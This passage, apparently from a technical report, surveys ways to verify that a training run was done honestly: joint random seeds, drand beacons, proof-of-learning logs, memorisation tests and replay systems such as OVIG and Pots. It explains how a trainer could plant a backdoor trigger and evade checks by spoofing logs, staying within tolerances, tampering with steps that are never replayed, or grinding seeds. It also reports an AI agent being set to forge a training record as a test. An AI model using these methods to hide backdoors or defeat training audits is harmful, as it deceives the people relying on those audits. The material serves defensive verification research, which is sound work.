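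This is consistent with Cleve's limit, because Cleve's cheater has to compute its fallback before deciding whether to quit, and the delay prevents that. Bonneau and colleagues prove that any protocol that beats the limit yields a delay function of some kind. A day's wait matters little before a training run that lasts weeks, though it would be useless for a blockchain that needs fresh numbers every few seconds. A and B do have to allow for fast hardware. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* models an attacker who buys faster machines when the prize justifies the expense. To cheat in the example, A would need a machine more than 144 times faster than the one B used to set the delay.

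The firms could also use a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random values at regular intervals. A beacon with a single operator carries the same risk as a seed that A chooses. Choi and colleagues point out that the operator could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The output would pass every feasible test for randomness, yet the operator could predict all of it.

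The drand network spreads that trust over many operators. League of Entropy (2020), the consortium behind it, launched the production version in August 2020. Its founding members include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile, and it now describes itself as a coalition of 15 independent organisations. The operators set up a collective key, then use threshold cryptography to generate each value jointly. According to Cloudflare, anyone can check a value against the key's public half. *future drand*, the documentation for a set of programs built on the beacon, states the main assumption that the values are safe unless enough operators collude to reach the threshold.

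A and B can combine the beacon with their own coin flip. They commit to their strings and reveal them by noon, then hash both with the drand value published at one o'clock. Neither knows the final seed when it reveals, so neither gains by quitting. If enough drand operators secretly helped A predict the value, A could force a restart, as the last revealer can in the two-party protocol, but it still couldn't choose the seed.

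### Fixing the recipe before the seed

A fair seed protects B only if A can't change the training setup once the seed is drawn. A therefore first fixes the code, architecture, data, objective and settings and publishes a hash of them all. After B accepts them, the firms draw the seed, and then training starts. *future drand* gives the same rule for lotteries, warning that someone who picks an input after the beacon value is public can search for one that wins. A small prize-draw website, *Random winners anyone can check*, follows this rule by locking the list of entrants, publishing its hash, and using the first drand value at least five minutes later.

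If A knew the seed before it fixed the recipe, it could get its planted vector without relying on luck. Suppose the recipe multiplies each input coordinate by a scale factor, as trainers often do to bring prices, quantities and dates into a similar range. Once A knows the first layer, it can pick any z and solve for scale factors that make the scaled z cancel in every row. This gives m equations in n unknowns, which have many solutions because n is much larger than m. The solution nearest to "all factors equal 1" changes the factors by only about √(m/n) on average. For m/n = 1/100 that is 10%, and the constants would look unremarkable to B. If A had fixed the constants before the draw, it could not have used them to control the result in this way.

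A could also try changes to the code that look harmless, such as drawing the layers in a different order or converting bits to normally distributed numbers in a different way. Each change gives a different first layer from the same seed. Choi and colleagues call this private trial and error "grinding". It is worse for B than restarts, because B never sees the attempts and can't limit them. The seed also determines the order of the data. If A could still change the dataset, it could arrange for particular examples to come last, so later updates would have little chance to undo their effect.

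The published hash therefore has to cover the program that expands the seed. B can then run that program and compare the result with the weights A says it started from, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training. It is harder for B to check whether A kept to the prescribed data order and dropout through all the later updates, and doing so requires evidence about the run itself.

If training began before the draw, the early updates would use random numbers that A had chosen. A could also finish a run, dislike the network, claim that a hardware fault had interrupted the run, and ask for a new seed. The contract should say that an interrupted run resumes with its original seed.

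### Networks built on an existing model

A's agent probably starts from a language model that someone else, or A itself, trained earlier. θ₀ is then a finished network rather than a set of fresh random numbers, and it already reflects all the random choices of the earlier run. The joint seed controls only the random choices in A's additional training and the starting weights of any layers A adds. If the original developer planted a trigger, the joint coin flip comes too late to prevent this, and the developer could use the trigger or sell it to A.

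The additional training can't be relied on to remove the trigger, least of all from a layer that A keeps frozen.

A and B can't jointly draw the randomness for a base model whose training ended before they met. But the developer of a new base model could publish a hash of its training recipe and take the seed from a later drand value. Any future counterpart could check that the hash was published first, which it couldn't do if the developer and its first customer had flipped coins in private. The counterpart would still need evidence that the developer followed the recipe and used that seed.

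For models that already exist, a developer could at best show that it had little room to choose, as the Anthropic team did for the elliptic curves. If it can demonstrate that the starting weights came from a standard generator with a 32-bit seed, it had at most about four billion draws to pick from. With κ = 0.01 and m = 10, the chance that any of them suited a vector chosen beforehand is about 4 × 10⁻¹². B would also have to account for any freedom the developer had in choosing the generator and the settings. The argument also works only if the developer kept the seed and the original code.

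## Proof-of-learning logs, their spoofs and the repairs

A joint seed fixes the random choices in A's training run, but B still has to check that A carried out the run as agreed. Repeating the whole run would take B about as much compute as it took A. B could instead ask A to keep records during training and then repeat a few stretches that B chooses.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a scheme, mainly to settle disputes over ownership. Someone who steals a network may claim to have trained it, but they have only the finished weights and would have to invent the training records that the real owner has. The scheme is also meant for model owners who outsource training to strangers' computers and want to check that the strangers did the work.

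### What the trainer logs and the verifier repeats

The trainer keeps a *training log*, also called a transcript, which contains:

- the weights after every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval
- a list of the examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings, such as the optimizer and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step

The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp, so nobody else can later present it as their own. If the data are confidential, the trainer can withhold them until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes stop the trainer from making up suitable data at that point.

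The verifier works through the log one epoch at a time (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

1. It checks the starting weights W₀, which must either look like random draws from a standard distribution or come with a valid log of their own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each epoch it picks the Q largest movements.
4. For each one, it loads the checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k steps with the logged batches and settings, and arrives at its own weights W′ₜ₊ₖ.
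5. It accepts the stretch if d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ, where d measures distance.

The repetition in step 4 is *replay*, and δ is the *tolerance*.

The verifier concentrates on the steps that change the weights most because a thief might train a fresh network for a few steps and then switch to the stolen one. The log would contain thousands of genuine steps and a single false one. When Jia and colleagues simulated this, the false step was about as large as the distance between two unrelated networks, and much larger than any honest step. A verifier who replayed the largest step in each epoch would find it. With 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who replayed the same number of steps at random would have a 1/390 chance of finding it.

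A shorter checkpoint interval reduces replay but requires more storage. Trainers commonly save the weights once per epoch anyway, so k = 390 would need no extra storage. But each epoch would then contain only one stretch, so replaying the largest stretch in each epoch would mean repeating the whole run. With Q = 1, the verifier repeats about a quarter of the run at k = 100 and 1/390 of it at k = 1, but k = 1 requires the trainer to store 78,000 copies of the weights over 200 epochs.

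### Why replay needs a tolerance

The verifier can't require an exact match. Graphics chips can add up long lists of numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences build up.

Jia and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They trained two image classifiers for 200 epochs each, ResNet-20 on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. They measured distance in units of the gap between two networks trained independently on the same data. After a single step, the replayed weights differed from the logged ones by about 0.001 units. An honest repeat of the whole ResNet-20 run, with the same starting weights, batches and settings, ended 0.955 units from the original, almost as far away as an independently trained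 network.

B therefore learns little by repeating A's whole run and comparing the final weights. It has to retrain from one checkpoint to the next, starting each time from A's logged weights, so that the noise doesn't build up. Because of the noise, B also can't simply compare hashes of the weights.

Software settings that force the chip to calculate in a fixed order reduced the error for the full ResNet-20 run to 0.569. They also slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. So the verifier has to set δ above the largest error that honest hardware produces and well below one unit. Any change by a dishonest trainer that shifts the replayed result by less than δ will pass.

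### Logs that passed without the training

A *spoof* is a training log that passes verification although the logged training did not take place. Jia and colleagues showed that several obvious spoofing methods fail, and conjectured that reconstructing the training steps backwards from the final weights always takes at least as much computation as training. They had no proof that spoofing in general requires a lot of computation.

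In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) spoofed the logs without any reconstruction. They made up the checkpoints and altered the training images, too slightly for the eye to notice, so that replay matched the fake checkpoints to within the tolerance, δ. The scheme had assumed that this tolerance was tight, but their neighbouring checkpoints were less than δ apart, so a replay that hardly moved the weights still passed.

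They tested the attack on the same two classifiers and on ResNet-18 with ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. An honest CIFAR log has 78,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, their faster version passed and took less time than honest training when the fake log had between 1,000 and 6,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, the range was 1,500 to 4,000. Since the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, the shortest passing logs took about a sixth of the honest training time on CIFAR-10 and three eighths on CIFAR-100. The spoofs also worked when the attacker used other pictures of the same kind instead of the owner's.

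Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group made up of the scheme's seven inventors and Congyu Fang, questioned these results in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They could not get the simplest of Zhang and colleagues' attacks to work, and neither had Zhang and colleagues. That attack involves adjusting images of 3,072 numbers each to steer about 270,000 weights. The better attacks worked, but with k = 100 and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance δ of 0.1 units. In the original scheme the verifier sets k, and the attack on CIFAR-100 failed when Fang and colleagues made k and δ ten times smaller.

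They then broke their own scheme with far less computation, in two ways. The first again exploits the fixed tolerance. If every logged step is much shorter than δ, the logged step and the replayed one can't differ by more than δ, whatever direction each takes. The attacker needs no training and no access to the original data. Fang and colleagues estimate that faking the stretch between two checkpoints takes at most as much computation as one forward pass, a single run of the network without any learning. Honest training takes as much as about three forward passes per step, or 300 for a stretch of 100 steps. The spoof passed on both classifiers with δ at 0.008, even against a verifier who replayed every step.

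Their other attack exploits how the verifier chooses which stretches to replay. Replaying a sample is as good as replaying everything only if the sample always contains a faulty step when the log does. A sample of the largest movements does not guarantee this, because the attacker can make those steps genuine and fake the rest. Jia and colleagues had warned of this in 2021 and suggested adding some random checks. Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with five checks per epoch, and the verifier always picked the five genuine steps. For a log with a checkpoint at every step, the attack takes about a third of the computation of honest training by their formula.

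### A tolerance that takes direction into account

Fang and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed tolerance with one that depends on the length of the step. Write g for the logged movement between two checkpoints and g′ for the replayed one. The verifier accepts if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and α is a constant. This also limits the angle between the two movements. With α = 1, the gap between g and g′ has to be the shortest side of the triangle that the three form. The shortest side lies opposite the smallest angle, so g and g′ can't point more than 60° apart.

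A very short fake step no longer passes automatically, because the tolerance shrinks with the step. Two unrelated directions in hundreds of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If g and g′ are perpendicular and have the same length, the gap between them is 1.41 times that length, and the verifier rejects the step. Honest steps pass because hardware noise changes their direction only slightly. Even when Fang and colleagues trained a network honestly with a learning rate a hundred times smaller, it passed in all five runs.

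They report that this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the experiments they show cover only the two kinds of spoof that exploit the tolerance. The other attack fakes stretches that the verifier never replays, which no tolerance can expose. To catch it, B would still need to change how it chooses stretches to replay, or replay all of them.

Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can yet prove a scheme of this kind secure, including the improved one. They did prove that, for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves this. But nobody knows how to calculate that tolerance, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. Nobody knows how to pick a small set of steps whose validity guarantees that the rest are valid, either.

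A third gap is that someone who steals a model's final weights might need little computation to construct a training run that is valid at every step and ends exactly at those weights. Fang and colleagues tried reordering the data, inventing data and changing the update rule, but never reached the stolen weights with less computation than training takes. In one experiment, no picture in the training set produced a step that brought the attacker's network closer to the stolen one. Whether a better method exists is an open question in learning theory.

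### Why a proof of ownership does not expose an escape clause

A did not steal its network, so that last gap hardly matters to B. Jia and colleagues' definition of security is a bigger problem. It requires only that a spoof cost at least as much as honest training:

E[cost of honest training] ≤ E[cost of a spoof]

where E stands for the average over the random choices. A thief who has to pay the full price of training gains nothing from the theft, so the definition allows for that case. But A may be willing to pay for two runs, one honest and one with a trigger.

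A also has to falsify much less of the log than a thief, who saves money by skipping work and so has to fake a large part of it. If half of the stretches are fake, five random replays will miss all of them only about once in 32 attempts. But A may need to alter just one stretch out of, say, a hundred. Five random replays would then have a 5% chance of including it, and B would have to replay 95 stretches to raise that chance to 95%. Choosing the stretches with the largest movements helps only if the alteration makes the movement unusually large, and A can check this before it hands over the log.

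Even if B replays the right stretch, A can try to hide the change within the tolerance. The direction-aware rule with α = 1 is designed to expose steps that did not come from training, but it would accept an honest step to which A had added a shorter push in some other direction. B could choose a smaller α, but α must still be large enough to allow for the noise in honest training.

The log also fails to expose tampered random coins. To check the starting weights, Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of weights below each value with the share that the prescribed distribution predicts. The test is good at detecting a network that has already learned something. On average, ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both still classified pictures little better than chance. But the test checks only the distribution of the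 values, not which weight has which value. Zhang and colleagues exploited this to start their spoofs close to the stolen network.

The test can't detect the triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues plant in the first layer, since even far stronger tests can't reliably find them. A could therefore truthfully log an entire run with tampered coins, and the log would pass. Such a log isn't a spoof, because the training took place just as A recorded it. B therefore still needs the joint coin flip.

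If A starts from an existing language model, the original scheme requires a log for that model and for every model it was based on. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. It would help B find out whether an earlier developer departed from its declared recipe, provided that developer kept a log and will show it. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances that each of its logs passes. If each honest log passes 95% of the time, a chain of five passes about 77% of the time, so B would often have to investigate an honest trainer.

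### A standard for trainers who will pay to cheat

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set a target closer to what B needs. It considers how a government could check whether companies or other countries follow agreed rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save part of the network they are training, and the developer would have to produce the transcript of the training that led to it. Shavit calls this task proof-of-training-transcript. The developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on constructing a false one than it spent on the original run.

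Shavit calls a protocol J-efficient if checking takes at most time J, and F-hard if no method faster than time F can produce spoofs that pass with more than a set probability. Jia and colleagues accepted an F equal to the time training takes, but Shavit wants F to be as high as possible, so that cheating becomes impractical even for a government.

The definition counts a transcript as a spoof only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by at least a chosen threshold. That suits a rule about total computing power or the general type of data. But B would have to set the threshold at a single example, because it can't tell in advance how few examples A needs to plant an escape clause.

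Shavit did not find a provably secure protocol, but suggested some parts of one. The trainer should generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known generator, so that it can't pass off a half-trained network as an untrained one. It should also publish a hash of the data and settings before training. At that point it doesn't know what the final weights will be, so it can't tailor a false transcript to them.

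Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A dishonest trainer would then have to submit its transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass. In a contract between firms A and B, however, B could use an undisclosed test as a pretext for backing out, so A might insist that a neutral auditor hold the secret tests.

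### Tying the seed to the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud turned some of these suggestions into a working protocol. (Dami Choi is not the Choi who wrote *SoK* with Manoj and Bonneau.) Their proof-of-training-data is meant to detect a trainer that used one dataset and claims to have used another. They want it to withstand any trainer with feasible computing power, whether or not cheating takes more computation than training.

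The trainer derives the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators expand s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer holds out the last examples in that order as a validation set, to test the network on data it has not seen.

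A fixed order protects against data designed to push the weights in a chosen direction. To design such data, a trainer needs to know the weights it will act on. Under this protocol, the trainer has to finalize the data first, because the data determine the starting weights and the order. Changing a single bit of one example then produces different starting weights and a completely different order.

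Choi and colleagues also argue informally that a trainer can't find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights. For B, this would mean that A can't find a harmless dataset whose genuine training run produces the network with the trigger. The argument relies on symmetry. Renumbering the b units in a hidden layer gives b! versions of a network that all compute the same function, about 10¹⁵⁸ versions for 100 units, and a run from random starting weights is equally likely to end at any of them. But the argument assumes that the versions are far apart, which Choi and colleagues did not prove, and it fails for models with a single linear layer.

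This seed offers less protection than a joint coin flip, because A can still try many seeds by changing r or a comma in the data. As with forced restarts, A has almost no chance of planting a vector like that of Bogdanov and colleagues this way, but it may find a more common outcome. The formula also covers only the data and r, so A could compute the seed first and then adjust the input scale factors in its code to suit that seed. A joint draw, made after A has published a hash of the whole recipe, prevents this adjustment and limits the search for seeds.

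### What a checkpoint has memorised

B also needs some evidence about every stretch, including those it can't afford to replay. Choi and colleagues get this evidence from the tendency of networks to do better on examples they have just seen than on new ones. They measure how well a network with weights W has memorised an example d by

M(d, W) = E[L(d′, W)] − L(d, W)

where L is the loss (the size of the network's prediction error) and E here averages over the examples d′ in the validation set. The change from one checkpoint to the next is

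Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

If the trainer used d between Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, this change should usually be large. The memorization of d then fades as training continues.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, saving 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. On average, the network had memorised each stretch of data best at the checkpoint saved right after it. They also examined Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in the model with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million, where it became faint towards the end of training. Checking only 1% of the examples was often enough to reveal the pattern, and sometimes 0.1% was enough.

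To test whether A followed the prescribed order, B picks examples that should have come just before a checkpoint and counts how many have a Δ above the median for the whole training set. If A had used an unrelated order, each example would have a 50% chance of being above the median. Chance alone would put 65 or more out of 100 above it less than 0.2% of the time, so a count of 65 would make B fairly confident that the checkpoint belongs to that part of the data.

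B can detect skipped data with a similar count. B finds the value below which, say, 10% of the validation examples fall, and checks what share of the supposed training examples falls below it. If A had skipped all of them, the share would be about 10%. If it is 2%, A skipped at most roughly a fifth of them. On GPT-2, this estimate distinguished complete stretches of training from ones in which the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the data. On the smallest Pythia model, it was too loose to be useful.

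The table lists the four ways of cheating that Choi and colleagues simulated on GPT-2.

| Cheat | Simulation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing two runs together | Switch to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A long jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints | Blend the fifth checkpoint into a final one | No memory of the claimed data |
| Skipping data | Leave out 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch | The count of poorly memorised examples, then replay |
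| Adding hidden data | Add 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one stretch | A larger movement of the weights, then replay |

The memorisation test did not detect any hidden data, because B can only measure the loss on examples it has, and A will not share any poisoned examples it adds. The protocol therefore has to rely on replay to detect hidden data, the cheat that matters most to B.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

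Choi and colleagues put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training. For 1% of the examples in each stretch, the verifier needs the loss at two checkpoints. It also needs the loss on equally many validation examples and on equally many examples from the rest of the training set. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, which gives

4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

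Replay requires further compute. With 18 equal stretches, each one that B repeats adds about 5.6% of the compute used for training, so three replays would bring the total to roughly 18%. B also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. If it has too little, Choi and colleagues suggest that it could ask the trainer to repeat a stretch and save more frequent checkpoints, and keep narrowing the search until the remaining part is small enough for B to replay.

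They acknowledge that any check using much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples. They say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights, and would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few stretches of training. They present the method as an opening proposal and invite attacks. In 2026, an attack defeated checks of this kind.

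The experiments show that the method is far from what B needs. One stretch of the GPT-2 run contains about 490 million tokens, so the 5% of added computer code came to about 25 million tokens. If A planted its trigger with a thousand examples of 500 tokens each, it would add only half a million, one-fiftieth as much. The weights might then move no more than usual, so B would have no particular reason to replay that stretch.

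The protocol also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own actions, because the trainer can't hash data that don't exist yet. A would probably train its agent partly this way, by letting it negotiate with simulated partners. A could fix the simulator and the seed beforehand, but a rounding difference might change one word in an offer, and the replayed negotiation would then go differently. A would therefore have to log every practice negotiation, and B would need evidence that the network produced them.

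## Replaying training steps to catch a planted trigger

Of the checks described so far, only replay can expose examples that A added in secret. But in proof-of-learning, A can escape detection by keeping its change smaller than the tolerance or by making it in a step that B never repeats. Since 2024, several groups have built replay systems to catch a trainer who tampers with a run, as well as a thief who never trained the model. They have made more progress on the tolerance than on the problem that B repeats only a sample of the steps.

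### Replay that matches to the last digit

If B's replay gave exactly the numbers in A's log, A could not hide a change within the allowed error, and B could just compare hashes. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact replay across different types of graphics chip. Without their method, the right software settings could make a run repeat exactly on one type of chip, but a second type still produced a different network.

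Results from different chips first differ in the last digits, so the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, which removes nearly all of the differences. Rounding fails when a result is almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip's result can fall just above the halfway point and round up while the other's falls just below and rounds down. The two runs then drift apart. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded such results, and the verifier copies the logged direction when its own result falls on the other side.

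Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and fine-tuned a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA chip, and every pairing of trainer and verifier ended with identical weights. The verifier had to copy only 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The rounding log is large because the trainer can't tell in advance which decisions the verifier will need. For ResNet-50, the log took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes over the run's 78,000 steps.

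Exact replay also makes disputes easy to settle. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which combines them level by level into a single root hash. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. This also protects A, since B can't escape the contract just by claiming that the replay failed.

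The rounding log gives A a new private choice. If A knows which chip the verifier uses, it can work out where its own chip and the verifier's would round differently, and log whichever direction it prefers. With n such places, it can choose among 2ⁿ networks. Srivastava and colleagues argue that A can't build a chosen backdoor this way, because all those networks come from the agreed data and settings. Their argument assumes that the verifier copies a logged decision only where its own result lies close to the halfway point.

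For B, this risk is a milder form of A searching for a convenient seed. Twenty free choices in the last step would give A a million networks with almost no extra computation, but these would differ only in the last digits of a few results. To get networks that behave differently, A would have to change its choices much earlier and repeat most of the run each time. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis of the risk to future work.

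*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra work for the trainer. It lets anyone exactly reproduce an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Ordinary processors are much slower at this, so the method looks better suited to settling a dispute over one step than to repeating a run. It also covers the use of a finished network, which could help with A's practice negotiations. B could check the multiplications behind a logged offer, and rounding differences would no longer change the wording.

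### What to compare when replay is not exact

The other systems tolerate some noise and use comparisons in which tampering stands out from it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) compares how networks behave. A client sends its training job to one cloud provider in stretches of, say, 2,000 steps. It also sends randomly chosen stretches to several other providers. Honest providers that start from the same weights should return networks that behave alike, even if they used different seeds, while a network with a backdoor trained into it should behave differently.

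The client measures the difference with a method called Zest, masking parts of some sample inputs and recording how each network's answers change. It then looks for the tightest cluster among the distances between networks, assumes the networks in that cluster are honest, and tests whether its main provider belongs with them.

The main experiments simulated 16 providers, eight of them honest and eight that each planted a different kind of backdoor. Most of the networks were small image classifiers. Over 15 runs, the method labeled 239 of 240 providers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest provider. In a smaller test with the language classifier BERT, it labeled all five providers correctly. It also remained effective when the attacker lowered the learning rate on poisoned data to a hundredth of the normal rate. Under the same attack, Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor detector for finished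 networks, missed half of the backdoored networks.

Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no equivalent for networks that generate text, as A's agent probably does. The method also checks each stretch of training separately, so a provider that continues honestly from a backdoored network passes. This is fair to the provider, but it means that a trigger planted in a stretch that isn't replayed goes unnoticed.

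*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, describes a way to check language models during training. After each step, the trainer hands over the new weights and the batch it says it used, and the verifier repeats the step for the last layers only. Training computes weight changes from the output backwards, so the verifier can stop after a few layers and skip much of the computation. The verifier accepts the step if its own last layers are close enough to the trainer's.

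Seddik and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. One of their backdoors makes the model refuse legitimate requests that contain a trigger, much as an escape clause would. When 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, their Llama model refused 56% of triggered requests, and the other three models refused between 16% and 43%. Checking only the output layer exposed these batches in the other three models. In Llama, it exposed only batches with at least 50% poisoned examples, unless the verifier also repeated the computation for some of the preceding layers. A check was sometimes three times as fast as a training step.

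The saving greatly weakens security. Because the verifier compares only the last layers, A could report those correctly and tamper with the earlier ones. The next check would then start from A's altered weights and accept them. Seddik and colleagues tested poisoned batches and hidden extra steps but not this attack. B could prevent it by repeating the whole step, but would then lose the saving. The method also requires identical hardware on both sides and becomes less accurate when one check covers several steps. It is hard to combine with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the output layer unchanged.

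*OVIG* compares gradients, the lists of numbers that show how strongly each weight affects the error. After repeating a stretch, the verifier has its own weights and the ones the trainer claims. It runs the same batch through both versions and calculates the difference for each weight j:

Δⱼ = |g′ⱼ − g*ⱼ|

where g′ comes from the verifier's weights and g* from the trainer's. A single distance would add all these differences together, and a change confined to a few weights might disappear in the total. The verifier instead sorts the differences and checks the whole profile, from the 1st percentile through the median to the largest value. No point may exceed a limit based on honest replays. To set the limits, the designers ran honest training on nine types of NVIDIA chip and one from AMD, took the largest differences they found and multiplied them by three.

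Honest training rarely broke the limits. Even before the limits were tripled, at most 0.43% of honest steps exceeded them. The tripled limits, when calibrated on a dataset of mathematics problems, rejected 1.1% of honest stretches of training on a dataset of general instructions, the worst result among the changes of setting tested.

The designers then attacked their own check along with three others. At each step, their attacker adds a push towards a wrong answer:

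G_adv = G_normal + λ · G_target

G_normal is the gradient from honest training, G_target is the gradient that favours the wrong answer, and λ sets the strength of the push toward that answer. The attacker uses the largest λ that still passes the check. The attack targeted the 100 examples that the network had answered correctly but with the least confidence, and it lasted 100 steps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, when each replay check covered one step.

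| Check | Strength λ that still passed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 1 | 86% |
| Memorisation test for training data | About 1 | 86% |
| Replicated execution | About 0.1 | 64% |
| Distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning | About 0.0001 | 0% |
| Gradient profile | About 0.000001 | 0% |

The distance between weights did worse in two other settings. On ResNet-152, it let 60% of the attacks through even when the verifier repeated single steps. On Qwen3-4B, it let all of them through when each replay covered 2,000 steps. The gradient profile stopped every attack in both settings. However, the OVIG paper tested its own simplified versions of the competing checks, not the full systems.

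The attack also lasted only a hundred steps. Under the gradient check on Qwen3-4B, the typical push was about 1/70,000 of what was needed to change the answer. If such pushes added up, a million-step attack would move a typical target about 14% of the way and might flip the easiest targets, but nobody has tested whether they do. The attack also changed answers to particular inputs rather than installing a trigger that works on many, which would probably need a stronger push.

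OVIG leaves out attacks on the optimizer state, which for many training methods includes running averages of past gradients that help determine every update. If A falsified these averages at the start of a stretch, B's replay would begin from the false values and move the weights just as A intended. The false averages would first appear at the end of the previous stretch, so to catch them B would have to replay that stretch too and compare the averages closely.

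The limits also need protecting. OVIG has the model's owner calibrate them, and in its setting the owner is the customer, who wants strict limits. In the contract between A and B, the owner is A, which would benefit from loose limits, so B or a neutral party should do the calibration.

### Who does the replaying

With exact replay, B needs only one honest verifier among several, because anyone who finds a divergence can prove it to a judge. But each verifier needs the weights and the data, and A may not want to give its negotiating data to several outsiders.

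OVIG relies on a committee that decides by majority vote, so A could get a bad run accepted by winning over three of five members. It also doesn't keep the data private during an audit. Replicated execution requires that the providers don't collude. Jia and colleagues needed about six honest providers for an accuracy above 95%. If at least half the providers plant the same backdoor, the client may mistake them for the honest cluster. B would have to choose the providers itself, and A would have to trust all of them with its data.

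Liu and Sharma avoid this by replaying updates on A's own machine. A small program runs beside the training and writes a signed record of every update. The record contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, and the program uses each signing key only once, so A can't go back and replace a record. The program decides whether to repeat an update only after recording it, and repeats each one with a probability of 1%. A therefore can't wait to see which updates will escape replay and tamper only with those.

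B receives the finished record and can check it on an ordinary processor without seeing A's data or training method. In a test with a language model of 2.02 billion weights on two graphics chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This division of labour is appealing for A and B because A does the extra computing and neither firm has to find verifiers that both trust.

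The program can't store the full weights at every step, so it stores a sketch. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with l columns and hashes the result, θQ. A change δ to one row of θ leaves the sketch the same only if δQ = 0, and Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. When the program repeats an update, it compares the sketches, the complete optimizer state and one weight picked at random.

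If A designs its change to escape the sketch, the formal guarantee depends on that one weight. A change to every weight can't escape it, so B has the full 1% chance of detection per update. But suppose Q has 21 columns and A alters 22 weights in a single row. The probability that the program repeats the update and picks one of those 22 out of 2 billion is

0.01 × 22 / (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

Such a small change may be too weak to carry a trigger, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

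Liu and Sharma also attacked the sketch directly. They searched for harmful changes to a model with 100 million weights, using only the directions that the sketch ignores. Every altered network in their results still failed the comparison. In exact arithmetic, these changes would not affect the sketch, so accumulated rounding errors probably caused the detections. An attacker who controlled the rounding more carefully might do better.

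The greater risk is that A controls the machine that runs the program. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program and assume that A can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. If A extracted the signing keys, it could write a valid record of a run that never happened. To test the program, they asked an AI agent based on the Kimi K3 model to produce a false record that would pass. The agent worked for eight hours without success. They don't present this as a professional security audit, and it is weak evidence that an attacker with months to work and a large contract at stake would also fail. They name a cryptographic proof of the program's execution as the stricter alternative, but their fast implementation doesn't use one.

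### How many steps B has to replay

All these systems become expensive if B repeats every step, so B will usually repeat a sample. Suppose it picks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and A has tampered with k steps. If a replay always exposes a tampered step, B misses all of them with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows the result for p = 1% and the share of steps B would have to replay for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

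| Tampered steps | Chance that B misses them all at p = 1% | Share to replay for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
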